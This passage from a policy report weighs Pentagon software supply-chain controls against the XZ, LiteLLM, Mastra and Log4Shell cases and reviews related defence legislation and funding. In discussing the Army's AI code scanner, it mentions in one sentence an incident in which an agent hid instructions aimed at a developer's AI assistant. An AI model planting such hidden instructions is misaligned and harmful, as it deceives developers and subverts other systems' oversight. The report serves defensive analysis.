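A state that stockpiles flaws would have to replace them faster. To keep a stock of 100, it would need about six new flaws a year at RAND's rate and 40 at the higher rate. AI also makes new flaws easier to find, so a state with good models could find enough replacements, but it would have more reason to use a flaw soon instead of saving it for a war in the distant future. Flaws in a rival's private military software would last longer, because fewer people can search that code.

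A state can still exploit a flaw it has kept secret after someone else finds it, until maintainers write a patch and users install it. That may take a long time, since thousands of reported flaws are still waiting to be fixed. The delay is particularly dangerous for the state if both sides run the affected library, because its enemy is more likely to know about the flaw while its own systems remain vulnerable.

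At a rate of 40%, disclosure is the better choice once the damage an enemy could do exceeds 2.5 times the yearly benefit of secrecy, compared with about 17 times at RAND's rate. A flaw in PyTorch or vLLM could easily do that much damage to a country whose own forces and companies rely on them. But disclosure doesn't help until someone fixes the flaw, so a government that reported its stockpile to volunteer maintainers without providing money or engineers would mostly add to their backlog.

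## The Pentagon's controls, tested against the cases

A defence programme can choose which code it installs, how soon it installs it, and what the code may do once it runs, but it can't make volunteer maintainers fix flaws faster. The table shows whether each main control would have protected the drone-video detector's contractor if it had been about to install the affected version before anyone published a warning. The table uses Mastra, the framework for building AI agents, as its example of the North Korean hijackings.

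| Control | XZ Utils | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Mastra | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for published flaws | No | No | No | No | No |
| SBOM | Only finds copies later | Only finds copies later | Only finds copies later | Possible warning | Only finds copies later |
| Fixed versions and a three-day wait | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, and it delays the patch |
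| Signature and provenance check | No | Not at the time | No | Yes | No |
| Comparing the release with its source | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Screening by nationality | No | No | No | No | No |
| Isolation | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |

### Iron Bank and scanning

To add a container to Iron Bank, a contributor supplies instructions for building it and a list of the outside files it needs, with a checksum for each. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Iron Bank's pipeline checks the files against the list and builds the container without an internet connection, usually on top of a base image the team has already hardened. Hardening means removing programs the container doesn't need, changing risky settings and running the software without administrator rights.

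Scanners then compare the components with the CVE catalogue and the settings with military configuration guides. The contributor must fix each problem or justify leaving it, and reviewers judge the justifications. Iron Bank signs the finished container and keeps scanning it, because new CVEs appear every day.

The offline build would stop a package from downloading a second program while it installs. The checksum helps less against a hijacked release. If a contributor had picked LiteLLM 1.82.7 during its two and a half hours on PyPI, the checksum would have matched the harmful file.

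Scanning would have failed in all five cases. The XZ backdoor and Log4Shell had no CVE entries before they were disclosed, and nobody had reported the LiteLLM or Mastra releases at first. Registries often remove hijacked releases within hours, and some of these releases never get a CVE, so a later scan might still miss a machine that had installed one. Iron Bank would probably have avoided the XZ backdoor anyway, because many of its base images come from Red Hat's enterprise Linux, which had not adopted the compromised version.

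The Army wants to vet code much faster. Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*, reports that from 23 October vendors would be able to submit code to an isolated environment before they had a contract. AI would scan the code there and approve it within minutes instead of months. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, admitted that the service had done "weird janky things" to bring in new software and did not always know how code arrived.

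A single monitored entry point is an improvement, and an AI scanner can find accidental flaws that have no CVE. Deliberate sabotage is harder to find. The XZ attacker disguised harmful code as test data, and the agent in the AISI incident hid instructions meant for a developer's AI assistant. Army officials also want vendors to get immediate feedback on what to correct, but a hostile vendor could use it to learn what the scanner detects, a problem the Defense Science Board foresaw in 2007. An approval also covers only the code the vendor submitted, and the next release of any dependency may be different.

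### What an SBOM can and cannot reveal

An SBOM lists each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies. The U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) applies to current and future programmes on five acquisition routes, from urgent purchases to major weapons. *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 CISA replaced the government's 2021 list of what an SBOM should contain.

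An accurate SBOM would have listed XZ 5.6.1 but would not have shown whether its maintainer was honest. The same applies to both LiteLLM releases. An SBOM becomes useful once somebody publishes a warning, because a programme can then use it to find every affected copy quickly. Finding the copies was much of the work in the Log4Shell emergency.

Mastra is a partial exception, because anyone who compared the new SBOM with the previous one would have seen an unfamiliar name, the imitation date library. But ordinary updates also add unfamiliar names, so someone would still have had to check this one.

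Secrecy makes SBOMs harder to use in weapons. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) records a discussion among 14 practitioners from 10 US government agencies. Some said that finding a vulnerability in a weapon's SBOM raises the classification of the information, so people often cannot use the SBOM on the network where they produced it. If the flaw affects several weapons, the information becomes top secret. Existing tools can put this information on a network that is not cleared for it, which then has to shut down. The developers who need to fix the flaw may not have the clearance to know about it.

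Some participants wanted to keep the list of components separate from information about vulnerabilities, which changes daily. Developers could then read the list without seeing anything secret. Vendors can supply a companion document listing which known flaws affect their product, but the participants did not know which vendors to trust. A vendor has an interest in reporting that a flaw does not affect its product.

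An SBOM for AI would also list the model, its version and its training data. For the drone detector, it would name the network that marks vehicles and the labelled pictures used to train it. The Pentagon has instead ordered software teams to record the models and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). That record could show which AI tool helped write the detector's code without describing the detector's own model. Neither list would show whether someone had tampered with the training pictures.

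### Fixed versions and a short wait

A developer can "pin" the exact version of every dependency, including transitive ones, in a file that usually also holds their checksums. The package manager then installs only those versions. Pinning kept users of LiteLLM's official container image safe in March 2026. But the developer must eventually choose a newer version, and the three-day wait that PyPI suggests gives other people time to find a problem with it.

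The wait would probably have blocked Mastra as well as both LiteLLM releases. Mastra involved more than 140 packages, and an attack that large tends to attract attention quickly. The wait would not have stopped XZ, which went undetected for 34 days. Log4Shell was in versions released over eight years, so pinning would have kept the flaw in place, and waiting would have delayed the patch.

### Signatures, provenance and rebuilding

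To sign a release, the publisher uses a private key to produce a signature from the file's checksum. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A provenance record identifies the repository and automated workflow that produced the release. Users can set a rule to accept a package only if the project's own workflow built it from the project's own repository.

XZ would have passed a signature check because Jia Tan was entitled to sign its releases. LiteLLM published no provenance records in March, so a missing record would not have raised suspicion. In October the genuine workflow built and signed the harmful version. A provenance record would have helped only if it had also listed where that workflow fetched its code, and if users had checked it. The rule would have worked for Mastra, because someone published the harmful release by hand. Log4j's vulnerable releases were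 genuine, so checking their origin would not have exposed the flaw.

Provenance records still rely on the build machine. A reproducible build avoids this by letting several people compile the same source separately. If their results match each other and the published release bit for bit, no single build machine added anything. Developers first have to remove harmless differences, such as build timestamps, that would otherwise make every copy unique.

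A comparison with the official source would have exposed the harmful code in both LiteLLM releases and in the Mastra attack, provided the checker found the official repository independently. In the XZ attack, it would have exposed the altered build script but not the hidden code, which was already in the repository. The Log4Shell flaw was in the source, so every faithful rebuild would have reproduced it.

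The detector's trained weights are harder to verify than its code. Computers round the results when they add fractions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A graphics processor adds millions of numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and training magnifies the differences. Two untampered training runs can therefore produce different weights from the same pictures and code. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and a different model of processor may still give a different result.

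### Screening by nationality

Screening flags fast-glob, which has had no known attack, and misses all five attacks or flaws in the table. Jia Tan's identity was probably false, and Log4Shell came from an honest mistake. The LiteLLM and Mastra attackers used genuine projects' credentials, so a background check on the real owners would have found nothing relevant.

Officials at the meeting that Miller and colleagues recorded were dissatisfied with treating foreign involvement as a yes-or-no question and wanted a way to measure the risk instead. One pointed out that China contributes a great deal to Kubernetes and asked whether agencies were supposed to stop using it.

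### Isolation

Isolation limits what a component can reach. A library normally has all the privileges of the program that loads it. One of the officials asked why a compression library could affect SSH logins. Engineers can run a risky library in a separate process, restrict which files it can open, and block network connections it does not need.

In every case in the table, isolation would have reduced the damage without removing the harmful code:

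- If the network had allowed SSH connections only from a few administrators' machines, an outsider could not have reached the XZ backdoor.
- A build server that could contact only approved addresses could not have sent its credentials to the LiteLLM attackers in March or October. A working LiteLLM server is harder to protect, because it must hold keys for AI companies and connect to them.
- The same restriction would have hampered the Mastra malware, though developers' laptops usually need wide access to the internet.
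- The usual Log4Shell attack made a server fetch a program from the attacker's machine, so blocking outgoing connections would have stopped it.

Isolation gives much less protection against false results. The detector's vision library has to pass pictures to the neural network, so a corrupted library could blur a vehicle without opening a forbidden file or contacting anybody. The contractor might catch this by decoding some of the video with a second, unrelated library and comparing the frames. An undisclosed flaw could still crash an isolated video decoder, but the rest of the system could keep running and restart it.

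One agency discussed at the meeting assumes that adversaries are already inside its systems and designs the systems to keep working anyway. That assumption is sensible for a detector with thousands of dependencies, but separating the detector's components takes engineering time and slows the software down. On a drone's small computer, that could mean processing fewer frames.

### Rules for faster buying and foreign influence

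The Pentagon's recent rules are meant to speed up software approvals while tightening security. The Software Fast Track initiative, which the department announced in May 2025, began on 24 April as a 90-day effort. The Department of Defense's *DoD Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management* (2025), a memorandum from the acting chief information officer, lists the initiative's four aims: to define security requirements, verify software rigorously, share information with vendors securely, and use standard risk decisions to authorize products faster.

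The memorandum also directs vendors to document the provenance of their components, "where applicable". Here provenance mainly means knowing who the suppliers are, which is weaker than having a signed record of how the software was built. The department says it wants more than vendors' own assurances and is exploring independent assessments.

The Pentagon's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* reports that companies were overwhelmingly willing to supply SBOMs. Some would make them themselves and others would use a third party. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told LinuxInsider that the Pentagon might increasingly decide for itself which open-source risks to accept, but that it might struggle to build the staff and systems to do so. There seems to be no public count of the products that Software Fast Track has approved, so its results are hard to judge. The Army's Project Gatekeeper has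 much the same goal.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's directive of 18 July 2025 followed press reports that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The directive forbids the department to buy any product that a foreign adversary could influence in a way that endangers a mission, and it gave the chief information officer 15 days to issue further guidance (Department of Defense, 2025).

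If officials applied that wording strictly to every component, they could hardly buy a modern AI system. The exception for products that present no risk to the mission lets them use judgement, but the directive does not explain how to judge an open-source library with contributors in dozens of countries. The existing programmes the directive relies on mostly check companies, their security practices or finished systems, and might not identify the maintainer of a transitive dependency.

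The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, deals with components more directly. According to Vance's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* (2026), SBOMs must include transitive dependencies, and programmes must assess the risks of open-source components, including possible foreign influence, how well the component is maintained, how trustworthy its source is, and how it guards against tampering.

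The instruction also requires the department's organisations to protect their build pipelines as critical infrastructure. This is a good response to attacks like those on LiteLLM, but it protects only the department's own pipelines, and outside projects will still build most of the code.

Harper reports that the instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI-made changes to functions critical for security or safety. That could catch mistakes by the contractor's own coding assistant. But open-source maintainers also use coding assistants, and the contractor usually cannot tell which parts of a downloaded library a person has reviewed.

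### Sections 1512 and 1513

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, specifically addresses the security of military AI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement an AI security policy that covers supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", such as malicious pickle files. The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August.

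There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon delivered either document. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, said three weeks before the deadline that the report was still due. Neither Harper nor Vance presents the September instruction as the missing policy. Section 1512 does not require the Pentagon to publish either document, so the committees may have received the report without an announcement.

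The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) also requires the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys and write the requirements into its contracting rules. The framework must address tampering, theft, poisoned data and supply-chain risks. It covers source code, model weights and the software used to evaluate them. The strictest requirements apply to highly capable systems that attackers are most likely to target.

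Section 1513 set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update due on the same day as the section 1512 policy. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits of each requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. That gives it considerable freedom to choose weak rules, though rules that ignored delay could leave programmes running old and vulnerable software.

The law requires the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the certification's second phase, due to start on 10 November, while it looked for ways to reduce the burden on companies. The suspension weakens one of the schemes the new framework is meant to build on, though it doesn't repeal section 1513.

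The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several adversary countries, with waivers for purposes such as research. It also describes a provision creating a team to set common standards for assessing AI models. A ban on a Chinese model is much easier to apply than a ban on Chinese contributions to open-source software, because PyTorch is the same package whoever wrote a particular line.

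### Proposals for 2027

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. For the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned safeguards were in place before people continued to use the system. It would also send Congress an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031.

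The draft defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a flaw in a "related component", so a dangerous bug in PyTorch or vLLM would qualify. Its definition of an incident is narrower, because the AI system itself has to cause harm, break its limits or perform badly. If a hijacked library stole a developer's passwords while the AI system kept working, the theft might not count as an AI incident, although contractors could still report the weakness that allowed it.

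The committee also wrote that the Pentagon does not know enough about the origins, maintenance and security of open-source software. It asked for a plan by 1 December 2026 that assesses foreign ownership and influence and estimates the cost. No public copy of that plan seems to exist.

Another section of the draft sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. It first requires security tests and a supply-chain assessment. These checks could catch an obvious problem, but the first backdoored XZ release was public for more than 30 days before anyone exposed it.

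A later text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. It also has a section on the cyber hardening of weapons. The section with the same title in the May draft would extend near real-time monitoring to at least three more weapon platforms. Such monitoring can detect strange behaviour without a CVE entry. Neither text was law on 8 December.

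Senators have proposed a separate bill on commercial AI that the military already uses. It would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### The price of caution

Security reviews can delay fixes for known flaws. Some officials at the meeting said that approval for an update to a certified dependency can take six to nine months, and that writing new code in-house is sometimes more efficient. In-house code avoids the wait, but few people outside the programme will test it.

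Suppose an unpatched flaw gives attackers a 0.1% chance of breaking in each day, and that the days are independent. The chance of at least one break-in during d days is

1 − 0.999^d

This comes to 0.3% for three days, 16% for 180 days and 24% for 270. Suppose that one release in 10,000 is hijacked, and that nine-tenths of hijacked releases are exposed within three days. A three-day wait then removes a risk of 0.009%. On these invented figures, waiting three days to install a release that fixes the flaw adds more than 30 times as much risk as it removes. Waiting to install a release with no security fix does not add this risk.

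A programme should therefore install urgent fixes quickly and wait before installing other updates. Attackers could respond by describing a hijacked release as an urgent fix, so programmes should compare urgent releases with their source code before installing them. A six-month review is hard to defend for either kind of release, unless reviewers find problems that a few days of public use would not reveal.

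The reviews also take labour. A full-time assessor who spent one hour on each of the 11,508 transitive packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted would need nearly six years. The detector needs fewer packages, and programmes could share their assessments, but new releases would keep making those assessments outdated.

Volunteers hold much of the information that assessors want, and they have no contract with the Pentagon and no duty to answer. In January 2022 a large company sent Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, a list of questions about Log4j, which curl did not use, and asked for answers within 24 hours. If hundreds of contractors sent similar questionnaires to the maintainer of a small package, answering them would take time away from reviewing code.

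Keeping a private version would give a programme more control, but the Department of Defense discourages it because of the upkeep. A store of unmodified, approved releases, which Lohn proposed and Iron Bank partly provides, takes less work to maintain, but it protects users only if somebody adds urgent fixes promptly.

### Europe's 24-hour rule

The European Union puts more of the duty to report on the companies that sell software. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

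The act exempts products that companies develop or modify exclusively for national security or defence. The drone detector would therefore be exempt, but a commercial operating system or network device that its contractor also uses would not. A military customer in Europe could benefit indirectly if a report led to a faster warning or patch. The act generally does not cover volunteers who share code without selling it, and it places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects used in business than on manufacturers.

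Unlike China's 48-hour rule, the European duty starts only when a manufacturer knows of an attack, so it gives governments far fewer secret flaws. It would not have applied when Alibaba's engineer first reported Log4Shell to Apache. Still, some reports will describe exploited flaws that have no patch yet, and a spy who obtained those reports would learn how to attack all the product's other users.

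### Paying the maintainers

Governments could pay for some of the volunteer work on code that armed forces depend on. Germany has done the most. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022 and now belongs to the Sovereign Tech Agency, had committed more than €20 million to about 60 open-source projects by the end of 2024. The fund gave Log4j's developers about €600,000. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 33,000 hours that one US cabinet department spent on Log4Shell would have cost $3.3 million, several times the German grant. Nobody knows whether an earlier grant would have exposed the flaw, but it would have needed to prevent only a few such emergencies to cover its cost.

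The Pentagon does not seem to have a comparable fund. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid for tools to find and patch flaws, not for maintaining the libraries. The House committee's request for an open-source plan covers policy, tracing and the resources needed, but does not mention payments to maintainers.

Funding would help with the backlog of AI-discovered flaws, since maintainers could hire people to check reports and write patches. Its effect on sabotage is less certain because, as Corbet noted about XZ, paid maintainers also welcome help from strangers. Sanctions could make it illegal to pay some developers in Russia, and contributors in other countries might distrust a project that took money from the US military.

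A fund could also pay an attacker. Jia Tan, who put the backdoor in XZ, would have been a strong candidate for a grant in 2023. Governments could reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to compare each release with its repository and ask about every unexplained difference. In the XZ case, that reviewer would have had 34 days to find one altered build script before Freund discovered the backdoor.
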